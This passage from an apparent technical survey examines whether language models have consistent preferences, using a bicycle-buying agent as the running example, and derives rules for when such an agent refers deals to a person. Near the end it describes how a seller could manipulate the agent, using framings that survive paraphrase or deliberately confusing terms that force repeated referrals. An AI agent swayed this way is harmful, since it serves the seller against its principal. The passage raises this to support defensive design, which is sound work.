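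Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent compares three offers, two at a time, and chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 80%. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds (7/3 × 4), so it predicts that the agent will choose A over C in about 90% of runs. Strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, requires only that the agent choose A over C in at least 80% of runs, the larger of the other two rates.

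If A beats C in only 60% of runs, the agent falls 20 points short of this condition, although the majorities still fit the ranking A, B, C. If A beats C in only 40% of runs, no ranking fits the majorities, because they form a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A.

### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent preferences and that these emerge as models grow. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model, related to Bradley-Terry, that gives each outcome its own score and its own amount of noise.

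In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. The fitted scores also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

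This is good evidence of a broad ranking, but weaker evidence about close decisions. The outcomes include receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model can easily rank outcomes so far apart in value consistently. A correlation can also be high despite large differences between particular pairs, as in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment with deployment contexts.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took $10,000 over the car, and always took the car over $1,000. On this reading, a model that has to choose between two options it values equally always picks the first. But a fixed lean towards the first option, like the one in Kireyev's hotel tasks, would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the model's choice in a close case depends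 on the order, and bargaining often ends in close cases.

The fitted scores also have to predict what a model does when it isn't given two options to choose between. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance, given how many paintings there are to choose from, but an agent that followed its ranking exactly would name its top option every time.

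### Making one option better

If an agent has a consistent ranking and prefers offer A to offer B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test of this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders.

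When models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they chose correctly 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. Against the same alternative, a model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the curves plotting choice rate across the seven steps met this condition. In an example on the *Incoherent Values?* website, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator. Two increases in the degree of happiness made the model less likely to choose it.

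These are the results for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. A "trend" is a statistically significant link between the step and the model's choices:

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
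| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

GPT-5.4 Mini scored better than the larger GPT-5.4, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning improved the scores of all three GPT models, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and lowered GLM's score.

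Opus leads partly because of how the score works. A model that always chooses the fixed alternative passes, however much the ladder option improves, because its curve is flat and never falls. Opus had the fewest significant trends in the table, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. A flat curve can be reasonable, since ten minutes of happiness, however intense, may not outweigh a life. But a model with a firm priority gets the same score as one that fails to notice the improvement.

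The measure can also be too harsh. The researchers give an example of a coherent curve that rises from 10% to 90% in seven steps. If a model had exactly those choice probabilities and its 20 answers were independent draws, the observed curve would still fall somewhere more than half the time by chance. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and report that most choices were decisive, so noise is probably not the main cause. Wording may matter more. The top step of the happiness ladder is several times as long as the original sentence and mentions laughter and tears, so a dip there could be another effect of rewording. Paraphrasing each step would help to show whether wording causes the dip.

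Most of the failures seem to be small. Curves that never fall fitted the observed rates closely, with an average *R*² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. A ranking can therefore predict most of a model's choices but get some of the close ones wrong.

### Trade-offs about the model itself

When a model bargains for itself, the ranking that matters is of things that might matter to it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested for such a ranking with a game where a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran the game 50 times at each severity level.

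Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Only four or five showed one that the researchers consider coherent (the paper gives both 8.3% and 10.4%). The researchers conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that picked 3 every time was following instructions and had a consistent ranking. The 45.8% of combinations in which choices changed erratically as the severity rose are better evidence. If a developer offered such a model compensation for accepting restrictions, its answer to one set of terms would be a poor guide to its answer to slightly different terms.

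### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model can be inconsistent because it switches between rankings, each of which is consistent. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, with 50 items in each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
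- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model received all 1,225 pairs in every task, in four wordings and both orders, several times each. Random letters labelled the options.

The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. They measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, as in the 20-point shortfall above, and averaged over all triples. Then they simulated a model with a single ranking and the same number of answers to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. It stayed larger when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts can't explain it.

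With wording and order fixed, the excess was typically 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The experiment was large enough to detect the second excess statistically, but an excess that small would make almost no difference to anyone relying on the model.

The test also rules out less than the paper claims. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even with a single ranking if some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose a vague advertisement makes the agent's estimate of bicycle A vary widely between runs, while the advertisements for B and C are clear. The agent could choose B over C every time but A over C only 65% of the time, even if A is on average its favourite. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows for such unequal noise, so these shortfalls alone do not refute it, but a cycle does. In one cycle, GPT-OSS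 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Why a mixture can produce a cycle

In a mixture, each answer comes from one of several rankings, which the model uses with fixed probabilities. Suppose the bicycle buyer has three offers:

| Offer | Price | Arrives | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | in two weeks | good |
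| B | $50 | tomorrow | worn |
| C | $58 | in a week | like new |

The agent ranks the options A > B > C by price, B > C > A by speed, and C > A > B by condition. If it uses each ranking a third of the time, it chooses A over B in two thirds of runs, when it ranks by price or condition. It also chooses B over C in two thirds of runs, and C over A in two thirds. These majorities form a cycle, although each choice follows a consistent ranking. Majority votes in an election can form the same kind of cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

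Chawla and colleagues' model has up to five rankings. Ranking *k* applies with probability π*ₖ* and has its own Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers also allow for a probability α*ₖ* that the model answers at random. When ranking *k* applies, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) × P*ₖ*(*i* over *j*),

where P*ₖ* is the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores. Averaging over the rankings, weighted by π*ₖ*, gives the overall choice probability.

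The next table shows how many rankings the fitted mixtures used. The count allows for unequal use, so two rankings used equally count as 2, and one used almost always counts as close to 1:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
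| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

One ranking was enough, or nearly enough, to explain the choices in 9 of the 28 cases. In the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 had a single ranking, under which children and pregnant women were protected and executives and criminals were sacrificed. About three rankings were needed to explain human answers to the same dilemmas. The most common, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's. Under another, with a weight of 26%, doctors and executives were protected instead.

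The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices on them from the rest. The mixture of rankings usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and half-lives, with little or no improvement for jokes and populations.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. City populations are a matter of fact, yet describing four models' answers about them took more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. An agent similarly confused about a bicycle's resale value would need the correct figure, and asking its principal what they care about would not help.

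The exact numbers of rankings are uncertain. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the two values of 4.9 are doubtful. The mixture model also has no variable for wording or order, so some of its rankings could reflect their effects. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 needed only one ranking, but its choices broke strong stochastic transitivity by about 3 points more than noise would explain, so the mixture does not account for that inconsistency.

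### A test that both accounts often fail

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and chose the worse one. The researchers used six sets of violations, from severe to mild, and two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read each choice probability directly from the model, which avoided sampling noise.

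In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Coin flips between seven items would do this only 0.24% of the time. But only 8 sets (13%) showed a strong ranking, meaning that the model chose the higher-ranked item with a probability of at least 90% in every comparison. Six of those 8 sets came from GPT-5.2.

A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets (22%). The researchers' test allows any number of rankings, but a mixture still constrains the choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 90% of runs and B over C in 90%. Its rankings can then put B above A in at most 10% of runs and C above B in at most 10%. In the other 80% or more, they put A above B and B above C, so the model must choose A over C in at least 80% of runs. If it chose A over C in only 70%, its majority choices would still fit one ranking, but no mixture of rankings could produce those percentages.

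Chawla and colleagues' model and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model are both such mixtures, so the 47 sets that failed rule out both. Position bias could explain some of these failures, because each set had a fixed order and a lean towards the first option would raise some probabilities and lower others. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging the two orders for each set of violations separately would have removed much of this bias, but Wasson and colleagues did not report such a test.

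When results were averaged across all six sets and both orders, the choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four models put physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, averaging produced a ranking that did not match the model's ranking in any individual set.

### Whether reasoning makes choices more consistent

Wasson and colleagues' models had to answer without reasoning. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning models satisfied the basic axioms of rational choice more often. They tested four:

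- **Completeness:** the model gives the same answer when the options swap places.
- **Transitivity:** its choices among three options do not form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** as the chance of winning $30 instead of $10 rises from 0 to 100%, the model switches only once between a certain $20 and the gamble.
- **Independence:** a model that prefers $30 to $20 should still prefer the $30 side when both are reduced to a 67% chance, with $10 otherwise.

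The prompt for the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its money. Passing them therefore requires following an instruction and doing some arithmetic, and does not reveal a preference of the model's own. The other two tests often gave no goal, so it may be unclear whose preference the model should report. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it could not receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

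Together with Ajayi and colleagues' results and the drop in preference reversals described in the last section, this makes it likely that reasoning often reduces inconsistency. Reasoning does not eliminate inconsistency, though, since GPT-5.4's curves still fell at some point in 41% of cases with reasoning on.

### Adding a third offer

Buyers often compare more than two offers. If an agent has a stable ranking, adding a third offer should not reverse its choice between the first two. Researchers test this by changing the menu, the set of available options. Some use a stricter standard, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when the rest of the menu changes.

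Choices can fail the stricter standard for a good reason. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) gives a well-known example. Suppose someone takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, it will replace about half of their red bus trips but few of their car trips. The odds of taking the car rather than the red bus then rise from 1:1 to about 2:1, although the traveller has not reversed any preference. A mixture of rankings produces this pattern.

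A better test is to add a third option that is plainly worse than one of the first two. No sensible ranking puts it first, so adding it should not change the odds between the first two, whether the model has one ranking or a mixture. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) ran this test and found that, of six axioms, independence was the one its models satisfied least. On its index, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920 and Gemma 4 only 0.122. The small, old model did better, which is another case where consistency did not grow with capability.

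A model can also pass over an option in a longer list even though it prefers that option in every direct comparison. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested two models built to choose from a list of answers. In 22% to 38% of their mistakes, the model had preferred the correct answer to each of the others when it saw only two at a time. A model that compares offers from five sellers in one prompt could therefore reject an offer that it would have preferred to each of the other four in a direct comparison.

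*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, from the documentation of the PrefGraph software package, applies menu tests to business decisions, including procurement. GPT-4o mini handled ten purchase requests under five system prompts, choosing from menus of two or three actions such as approving, asking for quotes or denying. At a temperature of zero, its choices fitted one ranking in 84% of the combinations of request and prompt. In eight cases, adding a third action reversed its choice between two others. When a department wanted $150 of standard office supplies from a $500 budget, the model's choices were consistent across all 15 menus.

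The only reversal that PrefGraph describes in detail comes from job screening. When the only options were to put a candidate on hold or arrange a phone interview, the model chose the interview. When it could also reject the candidate, it chose to put them on hold. PrefGraph attributes this to a tendency to favour the middle option, which people also show.

The method is too weak to establish that cause. Each menu at temperature zero got a single answer, and the documentation doesn't mention shuffling the options, so adding a third action could have changed the choice by moving the other two to different positions. The eight procurement reversals are worth retesting with the options in every order, and on a newer model. If the effect is real, a seller who wanted to sell a bicycle for $58 could exploit it by also listing a similar one in worse condition for $59, to make the first look like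 a bargain.

### What this means for a bargainer

These experiments tested choices outside negotiation. The models mostly chose between finished outcomes, with no counterparty to bargain with and no principal to represent, and many had to answer with a single letter. Choices tend to be more stable when the prompt states a goal or a limit (see earlier sections), so these results probably overstate how inconsistent an agent with clear instructions would be. They apply best to deals where the agent must trade off several terms and nobody has told it how to weigh them. No study here tracked a model's ranking through a conversation, so it is unclear whether dialogue would make an agent stick to the ranking it used first or switch rankings as new messages arrive.

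If an agent does mix rankings, running it many times and taking the most common answer can make its choices worse for its principal. Suppose it ranks offers by price in 60% of runs and by speed in 40%, and its principal cares most about speed. A single run uses the right ranking 40% of the time. A majority vote over a hundred runs would be more consistent, but it would almost always follow price.

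Averaging the scores is no better. In the three-bicycle example, each offer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three tie at 50%. Yet a buyer who cared about only one of price, speed or condition would have a clear favourite.

The principal has to supply the missing information. The developer can look for the pairs on which the agent's rankings disagree and ask the principal about them, for example whether having the bicycle tomorrow instead of in two weeks is worth an extra $10 and some wear. The developer then adds the answer to the prompt and tests the agent again on the same pairs, in both orders. If its choices still form cycles, it can be safer to have the model gather the terms of each offer and let ordinary code rank the offers using the principal's weights.

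## Uncertainty signals and a rule for holding back

A developer can't settle every trade-off with the principal in advance, so an agent will sometimes get an offer that it would accept in one wording and decline in another. If the agent detects this before it commits, it does less harm by abstaining, for example by referring the decision to a person.

### Four signals of uncertainty

The easiest signal to get is the probability the model assigns to the word "accept" or "decline" as it answers. It needs no extra calls because the software already computes it, though some providers don't reveal it. It is good at catching close decisions. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French inputs for six models and found that edits most often turned a correct answer into a wrong one when the two likeliest answers were nearly tied beforehand.

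This signal measures uncertainty about which word to use, rather than about whether to take the deal. If a model splits its probability between "accept" and "agree", the signal shows uncertainty even though either word would close the sale. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the same limit in token entropy, a related measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

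The signal can also fail when the model reasons before it answers, because the final word then mostly follows from the reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment on hard science questions in which answers that went against a model's majority answer were as firm as those that agreed with it. The dissenting answers had a typical lead of 20.5 on the natural-log scale, or odds of about 800 million to one. In Althoubi's own tests of Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

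An agent can instead give the model the same prompt several times and count the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The share of repeats that give an answer estimates the model's probability of choosing it, so this method works even when the provider hides token probabilities. Each repeat requires a full call, including any reasoning, and a few repeats give only a rough estimate. For example, ten acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 69%.

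Repeating a prompt can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to four-option science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement came from the order of the options. In a smaller test that shuffled them, the majority answer stayed the same every time for only 56% of the questions.

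A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example "90% sure". This takes only a few extra words or one more call, but the stated confidence may not match how often the model would repeat the choice. It can still supplement repeated sampling. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) separated right from wrong answers better by combining both signals with two samples than by using either signal alone with eight.

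A model's stated confidence can stay the same when its choice changes, though. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence stayed steady when they reworded the instructions, but also barely changed when the meaning of the answer did. They measured steadiness only across prompts that produced equivalent answers, so steady confidence isn't evidence of a steady choice. Asking a model to state its confidence may even make it easier to persuade, as it did in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026).

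The remaining signal is agreement across rewordings and orders, which measures how much the choice depends on presentation. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) rephrased multiple-choice questions about ten times each and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. This requires one model call per version, plus the calls that write the versions. With three small models, the score distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' token probabilities did. Accuracy usually fell by 5 to 10 points, perhaps because some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

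When an agent has several offers to choose from, it can run a check that takes less text than repeated sampling. In *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026) replace the model's first choice with "none of the options" and ask again. If the model picks "none", its first choice stands. If it picks another option, it then has to choose between that option and its first choice. This took about 2.2 times as much text as a single answer, compared with 4.6 times for repeated sampling.

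### Confident under both wordings

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent accepts "$55, delivery included" in 95% of runs and "$45, plus $10 for delivery" in 10%. In a real sale it receives only one of these messages. It has a 95% probability of accepting the first, with about 19 of 20 repeats agreeing, and a 90% probability of declining the second, with about 18 of 20 agreeing. The agent looks confident either way, and only comparing its responses to both wordings reveals that its decision depends on the seller's phrasing.

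Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, extend the comparison of flip rates with a same-prompt baseline to any number of wordings. Let *a* be the acceptance rate under a wording and *m* its average over all the wordings. If someone draws a wording at random for each of two runs, the chance that the answers differ is

2*m*(1 − *m*) = average of 2*a*(1 − *a*) + 2 × variance of *a*.

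The first term on the right is sampling noise, and the second is the effect of wording. Repeating one prompt measures only the noise. In the bicycle example, *m* is 52.5%, so the total is 49.9%, of which 13.8 points are noise and 36.1 come from wording. An agent that accepted 52.5% of the time under every wording would have the same total, but all of it would be noise.

Lowering the temperature can make an agent's choices depend more on wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to zero, the noise term fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the wording term rose from 1.1% to 5.4%. At a temperature of zero, a small difference in wording can completely reverse the agent's choice. Repeated answers to the same prompt agree, so a developer who checks only repeats will think the agent has become more reliable.

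With few runs, noise also inflates the wording term. As a check, Feng and colleagues labelled identical prompts as different wordings and ran each one twice. Simply comparing the observed rates gave a wording term of 4.1%, although the true value was zero. Their correction, which compares separate runs of the same prompt, reduced the estimate to about zero.

### When to refer

Whether an uncertain agent should refer a deal depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would want the deal, *g* the gain if so and *l* the loss if not. Referring the deal costs *c*, which covers the person's time. Assume for now that this person always decides correctly. The average results are:

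- **Accept:** *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*
- **Reject:** 0
- **Refer:** *pg* − *c*, because the person accepts only the deals the principal wants

Referring beats accepting if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*l*, the expected loss from unwanted deals. It beats rejecting if *c* is less than *pg*, the expected gain from wanted ones. Referring is therefore best when *c* is below both amounts. With *g* = $100, *l* = $300 and *c* = $20, the results are:

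| Probability that the principal wants the deal | Accept | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$260 | −$10 | $0 |
| 50% | −$100 | $30 | $0 |
| 80% | $20 | $60 | $0 |
| 95% | $80 | $75 | $0 |

At 80%, accepting makes money on average, but referring makes three times as much. The agent should reject when *p* is below *c*/*g* (here 20%), accept when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*l* (here 93.3%), and refer in between.

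In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same upper threshold. They need no lower threshold because they assign the same cost to a wrong refusal and a wrong acceptance. They also prove that the expected cost rises when an agent systematically misestimates its own accuracy. In the example, an agent that mistakes an 80% chance for 95% will accept and earn $20 on average instead of $60.

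The middle range disappears if *c* is at least *gl*/(*g* + *l*), which is $75 here. The bicycle buyer gains $5 from the deal and might lose $20 reselling an unwanted bicycle, so referral can be worthwhile only if it costs less than $4. An agent that stops to ask about every small purchase can easily cost its principal more than its mistakes would.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives a rule for referring deals to a person who can also make mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general condition, that an agent should refer a deal when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the person wrongly accepts or rejects a share *e* of deals, referring in the 80% example is worth 60 − 140*e* dollars, which is still better than accepting as long as *e* is below about 29%.

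The wording of the referral can cause such mistakes, since the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments reversed their choices when the wording changed. An agent that forwards the seller's message may pass the seller's framing on to the principal, so it should send the terms in a standard form, such as "$55 in total, delivered, $5 under your limit".

### Why the acceptance rate is not *p*

*p* describes what the principal wants, so the agent's acceptance rate, which describes the model's behaviour, can't stand in for it. An agent that accepts everything has an acceptance rate of 100%, however bad the deals are. In the bicycle example, the acceptance rate is 95% under one wording, 10% under the other and 52.5% on average. With the costs in the table, using these rates as *p* would make the agent accept, reject and refer, respectively, even though the principal's wishes are the same in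 all three cases.

A developer needs calibration data to turn a vote among the model's answers into *p*. This data records past offers, how the model voted on each, and whether the principal wanted the deal when shown the full terms. If principals wanted 80% of the offers that got seven votes out of eight, then *p* for the next such offer is about 80%. The data has to include offers the agent declined, or it will leave out the good deals the agent missed.

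Estimating a share near 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 offers, so doing this for five vote levels would take about 300. A firm that buys every day can collect that many. Someone buying one bicycle would have to rely on records from other buyers, who may want different things. More data also brings diminishing returns. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a guaranteed limit on the loss from imperfect calibration that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the limit takes four times as many runs.

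Calibration can make a large difference. In one test in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), uncertainty computed from a model's raw output probabilities had no correlation with the correct uncertainty, but after calibration the correlation was 0.74. The data should also cover the kinds of wording the agent will meet. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, among Qwen3-14B's answers with a confidence of about 46%, 51% were right on the original text but only 34% on heavily edited text. A record of only cleanly worded offers could therefore overstate *p* for messily worded ones.

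### Voting across versions

A bargaining agent can combine these ideas as follows:

1. Ordinary code adds up the charges and rejects any total above the principal's limit.
2. The agent restates the offer in four ways, one of them a plain list of terms, and checks that all four mean the same.
3. It puts each version to the model twice in new conversations, once with "accept" listed first and once with "decline" first.
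4. If at least seven of the eight answers agree, it acts on them. Otherwise it refers the deal.

If the model accepts half of the versions 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the agent will refer the deal more than 99% of the time. If the agent instead gave the model only the seller's original message, eight times, it would accept the deal 94% of the time when that message had the 95% acceptance rate, and decline it 81% of the time when the message had the 10% rate.

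Requiring all eight answers to agree would be too strict, because an agent that accepts 95% of the time under every version would refer 34% of such deals because of noise alone. Allowing one dissenting answer cuts this to 6%. Seven out of eight is still an arbitrary cutoff, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed thresholds as simple but brittle in the related setting of agents deciding when to use a tool. Once the developer has calibration data, the agent can look up *p* for the vote and compare the three average results.

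The test also depends on who writes the versions. In *Brittlebench* (2026), paraphrases written by language models harmed performance less than other changes to the prompt, possibly because models handle text like their own well. Some versions should therefore be written by people or imitate real sellers' wording.

A split vote can come from position bias as well as from a close call. Feng and colleagues had Qwen compare two candidate answers under two wordings and in both orders. At a temperature of zero, the votes often tied two against two. In 905 of 929 ties, all four calls picked the candidate shown first. Referral is still reasonable after such a tie, but the developer should also check for this bias.

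With ties treated as abstentions, lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to zero cut wrong decisions by 13 percentage points but raised abstentions by 15 points. Feng and colleagues estimate that the change was worthwhile only if an abstention is less than 87% as bad as a wrong decision, and the evidence that it was worthwhile is conclusive only if an abstention is less than about 17% as bad.

### When every version shares the same bias

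The vote fails if the model makes the same mistake under every version. An agent that values a $30 bicycle at $80 will agree to pay $55 however the offer is phrased, and the eight matching answers will make a bad purchase look safe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging over more wordings and repeats reduces the errors they cause, but not an error caused by the choice of model.

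Models often repeat the same wrong answer to a factual question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made these errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, though they made fewer errors of other kinds. A detector based on agreement between samples did about as well as chance at spotting the repeated errors.

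Asking a second model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. Ding found a less encouraging result. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. But Ding's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the first figure matters more to a bargainer. Two models that are both wrong always agree when the only choices are "accept" and "decline", so a second model helps only if it is wrong on different deals.

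Althoubi found in all ten comparisons that turning on reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. An agent that reasons may therefore misprice fewer bicycles, but when it does misprice one, its repeated estimates are more likely to agree.

A control that changes the terms, such as by giving the bicycle a cracked frame, can expose some shared biases. It takes one or two calls, but it can't detect the bias of an agent that responds to the crack and still overvalues sound bicycles. For that, the developer needs outside information, such as recent sale prices.

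### What is different when someone is bargaining back

Most research on abstention assumes that the question stays the same while a person considers it. An offer can expire, or the seller can find another buyer. If the chance of losing the deal during a referral is *d*, referring is worth (1 − *d*)*pg* − *c*, and it beats accepting only if

(1 − *p*)*l* > *c* + *dpg*.

In the example with *p* = 80%, that requires *d* to be below 50%. An agent should refer if the seller will wait until tomorrow, but may do better to accept if the seller has a second buyer ready.

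The agent can avoid some of this delay by asking early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring can help most before the agent commits to anything. The agent could ask the bicycle buyer whether a worn saddle matters before it contacts any sellers. It can also ask the seller questions, such as whether delivery is optional, without handing the decision back to the buyer.

The other side can learn from a visible referral. Suppose a buying agent immediately accepts any price below $50 and refuses any above $60, but says "I need to check" in between. A seller who asks $55 and gets that reply learns that the price may be acceptable, and has less reason to come down to $50. The pause could also help the buyer, if the seller fears losing the sale and lowers the price. To reveal less, the agent can answer every offer after the same delay and in the same neutral words, though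 this slows the easy deals.

The seller can also tailor its messages to the agent's procedure. It can avoid a referral by using a framing that survives paraphrase, such as an appeal to friendship, so that every version influences the agent in the same way. It can also cause referrals by making the terms confusing, and a seller with a poor offer might do this repeatedly until the principal tires of the questions and approves whatever the agent refers.

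One defence is to extract the price, delivery terms and condition, and build the versions from those facts instead of the seller's sentences. This removes much of the framing, but it can also remove a useful detail, such as a remark that the brakes need work. If a language model extracts the facts, the seller can try to mislead that model instead.

If sellers learn which wordings win unanimous votes, the calibration data will also go out of date. Principals may once have wanted 95% of the offers that got all eight votes, but that share will fall as sellers attach the same wordings to worse deals. The agent would keep accepting these deals without referring any of them. The principal therefore needs to review a random sample of the unanimous decisions, as well as the deals the agent refers.

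## How well abstention works in practice

A referral rule that leaves the model to decide when to hold back helps only if the model recognizes when it is unsure and then holds back. Most experiments on whether models do this use exam questions with known answers.

### Acting on stated confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models how they would score each answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" scored 0. They varied λ between 0.1 and 100 and asked the models to state their confidence. By the same reasoning as for accepting a deal, a model that is right with probability *c* should answer only if

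*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The bicycle buyer gains $5 from a good purchase and might lose $20 on a bad one, so λ is 4. An agent with nobody to ask should therefore accept only if it is at least 80% sure the purchase is good. The threshold rises to 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

The models stated about the same confidence whatever the penalty, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But they also kept answering at about the same rate. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The score is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, which puts different penalties on one scale. For the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the model's own stated confidence.

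| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score from the model's decisions | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
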